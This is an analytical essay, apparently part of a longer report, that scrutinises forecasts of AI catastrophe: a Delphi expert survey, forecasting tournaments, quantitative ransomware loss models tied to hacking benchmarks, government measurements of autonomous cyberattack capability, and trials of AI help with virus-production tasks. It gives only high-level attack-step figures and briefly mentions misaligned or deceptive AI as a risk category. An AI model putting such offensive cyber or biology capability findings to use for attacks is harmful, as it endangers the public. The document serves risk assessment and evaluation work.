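A government needs a probability of harm to apply the rule for acting early, and the official scenarios don't include one. The most detailed probabilities for 2030 come from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. On average, its 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 below 1%. The two groups were forecasting different things, which may explain much of the gap.

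### The panel and the question

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited experts by emailing people from their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks and opening a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, but they did not need a record of accurate forecasts.

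Of the participants who named an employer, 45% worked at universities. Twelve worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,700 documented risks into seven groups: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, people's dependence on AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

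For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each was over the five years to 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The table shows two of the ten kinds of harm that define the levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
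|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Two more rounds followed the first in October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three.

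### The leading risks

The table lists the risks with the most complete published figures. The figure for environmental harm under business as usual comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The figure for misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values) is its level after mitigation plus the reported reduction.

| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
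|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | | 12% | 29% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% | |

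"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both categories.

The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the panel at random many times and seeing how much the average changes. The intervals show how the result might change with a different draw of similar experts, but not whether such experts tend to be right. The interval for false information runs from below 10% to well above it, so the headline count of 18 could easily have been 17 or 19. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold.

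The ranking is also uncertain. The top five risks all have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity, which was rated only by experts who said they knew the subject.

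The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. It rated AI users and other people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a single hurricane can cost the United States more than that. Yet a loss of this size is in the same severity level as a million deaths or human extinction. Dividing the $100 billion threshold by the million-death threshold gives $100,000 per death, far less than the value governments of rich countries usually place on saving a life.

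The other kinds of harm make the catastrophic category broader still. It includes a total surveillance state, global democratic collapse and, for infrastructure, multiple countries losing electricity. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for hours, and on a literal reading a similar blackout caused by AI would qualify. MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible, so reaching the catastrophic level in one of the ten kinds of harm was enough.

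Neither the question nor the supplement specifies whether experts should count losses from one event or all losses over five years. This matters a lot for fraud and cybercrime, which cause many moderate losses every day. Several experts evidently added up the losses, because their comments mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion over five years. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded that threshold. The researchers also seem to have had yearly totals in mind. They raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

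On the cumulative reading, an expert who accepts those estimates of cybercrime should give a catastrophe nearly a 100% chance. The panel's average of 21% implies that few experts did, but even a few such answers could have raised the average substantially. If 15 out of 100 experts answered 95% because they thought AI had already passed the threshold, and the other 85 answered 8%, the average would be 21% and the median 8%. The published averages can't show how many experts answered this way.

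Experts also had to decide whether benefits should offset losses. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on this scale, even if AI made society as a whole much richer.

The study did not collect separate estimates for each type of harm within the catastrophic level, so the chance of a million deaths could make up a large or very small part of the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

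### The effect of mitigation is also an opinion

Experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% without new safeguards and about 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The difference shows how much they expect these cost-effective safeguards to help, and is not evidence that the safeguards would actually remove nearly half of the risk. The experts' average severity estimates were also lower with mitigation for all 24 risks, by a statistically significant amount. This shows that they consistently expected mitigation to help, but statistical significance does not measure whether their expectations are accurate.

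The experts pictured the safeguards differently. For misalignment, one expert expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. For cyberattacks, another imagined that attackers and defenders would both have powerful AI, and that society would get better at rebuilding after attacks. One expert noticed that their estimate for overreliance had moved by about five points, and wondered how much of that came from a preference for round numbers.

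Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the highest risks fell by the most percentage points. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce or that work on them has already begun, and a high estimate also has more room to fall. The shares in the table partly account for the last reason and still range from 29% to 58%, although small panels and rounding make the exact differences unreliable.

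Competitive dynamics shows the largest proportional fall, perhaps because of how the scenario is worded. The risk is that rival companies and states will rush out unsafe systems, but the scenario assumes that organisations and governments make efforts to address AI risks. It therefore treats part of the problem as already solved, without explaining what would persuade rivals to make those efforts.

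Even with mitigation, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. Power centralisation, like inequality and unemployment, depends heavily on who owns AI systems and who profits from them, and safeguards built into a model would do little to change that.

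### Why the 18 probabilities cannot be combined

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (1 − 0.1)^18 = 85%

The risks are not independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against turning their probabilities into one overall figure. The categories overlap, and some cause others. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe releases and races between developers. If a company rushed out a model that attackers then used to shut down a continent's power supply, the same disaster could count under governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

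If the risks overlapped completely, with the smaller ones occurring only as part of the largest, the chance of any catastrophe would be no more than 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. If they tended to occur separately, the chance could be higher than the 85% that independence implies. A more realistic case lies between complete overlap and independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly in general. If so, each risk has a 46% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if not, each has a 1% chance. Every risk still has an overall probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 33%. The study has no data on how the risks are related, so its results are consistent with both 33% and 85%.

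The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the risks are related. Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance and six with at least a 5% chance give an expected total of at least 2.1. If the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 21.5%, then an average of about ten risks would have to turn catastrophic together whenever any did. A single disaster that falls under many of the categories could cause this, but then the 24 risks would be much less distinct than the list suggests.

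### Much lower estimates from a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a far stricter definition. As Hadshar explains, it counted an AI catastrophe only if more than 10% of humans died within five years, or about 800 million people today. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030. Their panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these estimates and about 2,000 times the lowest.

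The difference in thresholds could account for the whole gap. In many kinds of disaster, the chance of more than x deaths falls roughly as a power of x:

P(deaths > x) = k × x^(−α)

Here k is a constant and α measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Moving from a million deaths to 800 million divides the probability by 800^α, which is about 60 if α is about 0.6 and about 2,000 if α is about 1.15, but only about 7 if α is 0.3. Nobody knows the right value for AI. The Delphi threshold is easier to meet than a million deaths because financial losses alone can meet it, and this leaves even less for other causes to explain.

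The tournament also asked for an overall probability, with no assumption about safeguards, whereas the Delphi figure assumes no new ones. This difference has a fairly small effect, since the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities would fall only to 12% even if pragmatic mitigations were certain. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas tournament results are usually quoted as medians. In the cybercrime example above, the mean is 2.6 times the median. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so some of its forecasters might well give higher numbers today.

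Saeri and colleagues argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a thousandth of the deaths but twice the losses in the panel's threshold. An order of magnitude is also a wide margin, since a risk that the panel put at 20% could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

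### What remains when the threshold is the same

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed even though they answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the tournament's AI experts gave human extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100, compared with 0.4% for superforecasters. The experts were also more pessimistic about global risks in general. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. So part of the gap between the Delphi panel and superforecasters probably comes from the kind of people who answered.

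Self-selection could have raised these estimates. People worried about AI are more likely to work on AI risk and to answer a long survey about it, and the Delphi panel rated only the risks in which its members specialised. Only 20% of those invited responded, so the effect could be large. If their estimates averaged 20% and the other invitees would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but have no answers from the people who didn't respond. The bias may be weaker than in this example, because specialists also learn reasons why a risk is manageable. The low severity ranking of overreliance is weak evidence that specialists don't always rate their own subject as the most dangerous.

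Even a perfectly representative panel could be poorly calibrated and give probabilities that are systematically too high. Dividing 100 points among five levels may inflate them, because someone with no idea might give each level 20. Superforecasters have better records, but only on ordinary events over short periods, and as discussed above, they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the argument about extinction either, because it would barely favour a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%.

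The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out whether discussion could settle the disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%, so the estimates differed by a factor of about 170. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so a typical expert and a typical superforecaster would probably disagree less.

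The two groups worked together to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. Neither group moved much towards the other. Answering one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg treats the exercise as a test of the limits of such collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

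The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity through a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. This suggests that the sceptics thought severe harm from AI was plausible, but expected it to take much longer or to fall short of ending human civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed most of the disagreement to different expectations about the long term and to world views that differ on more than AI. People who think the world usually changes slowly will want stronger evidence before they accept a forecast of sudden disaster.

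World view probably affects forecasts for 2030 too, but the collaboration can't show by how much because its main question was about 2100. Researchers could better separate the causes of the gap by asking superforecasters the Delphi study's question, with the same levels of harm and both scenarios. If their answers were close to the panel's, the threshold would explain most of the gap. If they were still 50 times lower, self-selection, calibration and world view would have to explain it.

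### Whether the risks are "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action to reduce it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, says this of "most established" frameworks. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation. But the two sources that Saeri and colleagues cite for the claim are both guidelines for American dams, from the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

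Tolerable-risk standards usually divide risks into three bands: those small enough to accept without special measures, larger ones that are tolerable if the owner has reduced them as far as is reasonable, and those above some limit, which require action. The Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams use two main thresholds. The case for action grows once the chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 10,000 a year, or expected deaths exceed about 0.001 a year, which is one per thousand years.

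A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times the first yardstick. If every catastrophe killed a million people, expected deaths would be about 21,000 a year, or 21 million times the second yardstick. Most of the panel's catastrophes might not involve mass death, but even if only one in a thousand killed a million people, expected deaths would still be about 21 a year, or 21,000 times the second yardstick.

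The tournament's estimates would fail the same test. Even the most sceptical estimate, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths between 2022 and 2030, works out at about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The risk would therefore count as intolerable whether the Delphi panel is right or 2,000 times too pessimistic, so the standard can't be used to judge the panel's accuracy. A technology that might kill a million people would pass only if the chance of its doing so were below one in a billion a year, which is too small for any survey to measure.

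Dam standards were also designed for a different kind of estimate than a panel average. Engineers can break a dam's failure into steps, such as a flood, a blocked spillway and a breach, and check the probability of each against inspections and records of other dams. They can estimate how many people live downstream, and they know who owns the dam and could repair it. The Delphi figures combine experts' opinions about mass death, financial loss and the collapse of democracy, and those experts understood the thresholds differently. An expert's 10% may be a sensible summary of what that expert believes, but no one can inspect the steps behind it.

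The early-action rule is a better guide because it compares the probability of harm with the downsides of acting and of waiting. To use it, a government must also specify which danger it wants to prevent. A finance ministry worried about a $100 billion loss should start from the Delphi figures, discounted for self-selection and the unclear threshold, because the tournament had no question about losses of that size. For a plan to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, the tournament is much more relevant, and using the panel's 21.5% would be a serious mistake.

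## Models that turn capability into expected damage

A panel's overall probability of catastrophe is hard for others to check. A quantitative risk model splits the forecast into factors, such as the number of attackers and their success rate, which researchers can estimate and dispute one at a time. In such a model, a more capable AI system increases expected damage only if it changes at least one factor. The most detailed models so far cover cybercrime and biological attacks.

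### Four factors

The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

expected loss per year = N × A × p × D

N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs a victim $50,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes and an expected loss of $10 million.

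If AI doubles the number of attempts per fraudster and changes nothing else, the loss doubles to $20 million. If it doubles all four factors, the loss rises 16-fold (2⁴) to $160 million. If every factor grows by 20% a year, the loss roughly doubles each year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), though someone looking for a single large effect of AI on crime could easily overlook four changes of that size.

The factors often depend on one another, so changing one while holding the others fixed can be misleading. Suppose easy-to-use AI tools attract another 1,000 fraudsters, but the newcomers are less skilled and succeed in only 0.5% of their attempts. The number of fraudsters doubles, but the number of successes rises only from 200 to 250. Applying the old success rate to everyone would give 400.

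An expected loss also doesn't measure how much losses vary from year to year. A 1% annual chance of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected loss as the 200 frauds, $10 million a year, but an insurer would need far larger reserves to cover it.

### Ceilings, bottlenecks and thresholds

Damage rarely grows in proportion to capability, partly because some factors have a ceiling. An attack that works 2% of the time could become 50 times as likely to succeed, but one that already works half the time can only become twice as likely. Damage per success is also limited, since a company can't pay a ransom larger than it can raise.

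Attacks with several steps also have bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has four steps, three of which succeed 80% of the time and one only 4% of the time. The whole attack then works about 2% of the time. An AI system that made the three easier steps certain to succeed would raise this to 4%, the most that progress on those steps could achieve. If a later system raised the hardest step to 80%, the attack would work 41% of the time even with no improvement in the other three. Test scores would rise for years with hardly any extra damage, and then damage would jump 20-fold.

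Expected damage can jump in a similar way when crossing a threshold attracts more attackers. If an attempt costs a criminal $500 and a success earns $20,000, attacks are profitable only when more than 2.5% of them succeed. At a 2% success rate, few people would bother. A rise to 3% increases successes per attempt by only half, but it makes the crime profitable. If that attracted ten times as many fraudsters in the earlier example, the expected loss would rise from $10 million to $150 million.

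### A ransomware model in detail

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to measure and manage AI risk. The model they describe most fully covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

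The baseline scenario assumes that AI gives attackers no useful help. It has an estimated 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a most likely success rate of 6.4%. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. This gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year.

The 6.4% comes from splitting an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Nine of the steps can fail:

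0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 6.4%

An AI system that perfected the five steps that already succeed at least 80% of the time would only about double the overall success rate. Perfecting the first three steps in the formula, which now succeed 60%, 50% and 70% of the time, would raise it almost fivefold.

Most of the inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues estimated 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, by multiplying about 700 partners of ransomware gangs by a series of assumed shares. They calculated attempts per group in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. They got the 350 by dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were half that, the same method would give twice as many attempts and the same number of successes. This error wouldn't affect an estimate of today's losses, but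 it would affect a forecast, because a lower success rate leaves more room for AI to raise it.

They also compared the result with outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned about as much as the people in these groups, total ransom payments would be around $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the baseline is at least of the right order of magnitude.

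### From benchmark scores to losses

To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked security experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had used the same approach with Cybench alone. Its experts thought an AI system that could solve the whole benchmark would raise the probability of success to between 40% and 65%.

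In the full study, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and give a range and a written reason for each. A group discussion and a second round followed. Of the 43 experts the researchers approached, nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence.

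A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows the results for the ransomware model. The two columns with AI come from the simulated experts, and the first five rows use most likely values. The third and fifth rows are products of these values, calculated before rounding.

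| | No help from AI | Leading AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| The four factors multiplied | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |
| Most likely loss in the simulation | | $103 million | $196 million |
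| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

No factor triples between the first column and the last, but their product rises nearly sixfold. The simulation's most likely losses are much lower, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that most likely succeeds 66% of the time has less room to rise above that rate than to fall below it, so across nine steps the shortfalls outweigh the gains. The $103 million comes from the simulation and the $102 million baseline from simple multiplication, so their similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

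The range for the AI of October 2025 spans a factor of about 200 and overlaps almost entirely with the range for the stronger system. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on the chance that each step would succeed, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. In the human estimates, a few extreme outcomes accounted for much of the expected damage, so the average loss was higher than the loss in three-quarters of the simulated draws.

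In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the loss fell. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the way the researchers built the averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

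Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 40 attackers, with 10 the most likely and an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 11 but gives a narrower range of 5 to 17, the average drops to 11. The model then shows fewer attackers even though the expert expects more. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often failed to reproduce the wide, lopsided ranges of the baseline.

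They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The comparisons within each model are more useful. No single factor was the main driver in all nine models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver in any of them. In their written reasons, the experts described both ceilings on how much AI could help attackers and bottlenecks it would have to overcome first. They thought AI could do little about a network whose owner keeps its parts separate, or about whether a victim can afford to pay. For attacks on large infrastructure, they expected little help from AI until it could handle sophisticated exploits, and much more after that.

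### Stronger models and undefended networks

The capability levels in these models soon became outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Over three years, doubling every eight months gives 23-fold growth, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about 200-fold.

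A separate study by the research firm Lyptus also found that offensive cyber capabilities are growing, but at a slower pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on these tasks, compared with 12 hours on METR's software suite, although the two studies used different set-ups.

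AISI's suite is already too easy for the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it means the results understate what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

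AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

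These rates can't serve directly as p in the formula, because the simulated networks are small, the AI model starts with access, and nobody defends the network. In the ransomware model above, getting in fails 40% of the time. If each try inside a network has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed will succeed 97% of the time. If each failed try also carries a 50% chance that a defender notices and shuts the attacker out, the chance of success falls to 46%, and the 40% failure rate for getting in reduces it to 28%. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which would let researchers replace some of these invented numbers with measured ones.

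The range results cast doubt on one part of the ransomware model. Murray and colleagues based their capacity limit of 150 attempts a year on staff time, at about five person-days per attack. Even for AI that solves both benchmarks, their simulated experts raised the most likely number of attempts only from 200 to 250, arguing that more attacks would need more infrastructure and attract the police. But an AI agent that can carry out dozens of steps alone replaces much of the staff time, so 250 looks too low, at least for groups that can get such an agent. More groups may soon be able to, because AISI reports that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025.

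### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Biological attacks are much harder to model because there are few past cases from which to estimate any factor. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

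When the participants considered protections on companies' closed models combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median expert's estimate fell back to about 0.4%. On these figures, the two measures would remove more than 90% of the increase, but, as in the Delphi study, this is only expert opinion. Protections on closed models also don't apply to open-weight ones.

Over five years, a 0.3% annual risk compounds to 1.5%, and a 1.5% annual risk compounds to 7.3%. The higher figure applies only if models reach the stated capabilities, so it is not a forecast for 2030.

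*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to the four-factor formula. It covers attacks by lone individuals. Suppose AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The report estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

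Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic instead killed 100,000 people, the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the same increase in probability would mean 850 expected deaths a year. Changing the assumed size of the epidemic therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 14, while AI changes the probability of an epidemic by a factor of roughly seven.

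### A laboratory trial with novices

Both estimates depend on AI giving people real help in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence for this, found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Good evidence of uplift requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked individually on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from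 its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI greatly reducing people's success or greatly increasing it.

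The other results lean slightly in favour of AI. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the three tasks, with 69% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they added the analysis after the trial, having seen how few people completed the tasks.

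AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This interval starts just above the top of the laboratory trial's interval. The tasks came from eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and some participants had up to 13 hours. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that people need more than written answers to work with living cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

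The UK government gives a more alarming account in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which says that AI is already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't have done. This could be true of particular tasks, but the trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't support it for the whole sequence of tasks.

### What the null result means for 2030

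A null result based on few successes rules out less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned the trial expecting much higher success rates.

The result is still meaningful evidence against AI doubling or tripling the odds of success, though far from a refutation. Given that nine people succeeded, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds, and about six times as likely as if it triples them. Someone who began with equal confidence in "no effect" and "doubles the odds" should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. The other tasks, on which the AI group did slightly better, would raise that estimate a little.

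Experts and superforecasters in a companion study had expected a much larger effect, predicting success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were too high, and the main result gives no evidence that AI doubled the success rate. Forecasters have usually underestimated models' benchmark scores, but here they overestimated what beginners would achieve with a model's help.

This weakens the case for the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts made that estimate conditional partly on a test of virology knowledge, and Hong and colleagues chose models that already did very well on such tests. Yet novices who used the models did no better on the main outcome than novices who didn't. Anyone who expected good test scores to lead quickly to laboratory success should lower their estimate of the risk from 2025 models.

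The laboratory trial is a much weaker guide to the models of 2030. The leading models in the trial were often wrong about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and such errors will probably become rarer as models improve. Most participants also had no access to GPT-5 until the last weeks of the trial, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Users may also get better at working with the models. Zhang found that AI models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture of their work. But more use alone may not help, since the people who used AI most in the trial were not measurably more successful at growing cells.

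The trial also tested only beginners. AI might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. If most of the danger comes from people with some training, a null result among undergraduates is weak evidence about that danger. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. AI that helped them would not necessarily help someone who had to find a laboratory and use it without attracting attention.

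The trial can't rule out the scenario in the bioterrorism report. At the top of the trial's interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of just over ten percentage points, which is what the report assumes. A larger trial with current models could be much more informative. If the success rate without AI stayed near 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

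### The weakest link in each model

The weakest step in the cyber models is the one from benchmark scores to criminal behaviour. Nobody has data on how the number of ransomware groups changes when an AI system solves one more hacking puzzle, so every such estimate is a judgement, made in eight of the nine models by a language model. Better data on a single factor wouldn't be enough, because Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. The researchers also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. Ransomware is common enough, though, for researchers to compare the predicted losses with real ones every year and correct the model.

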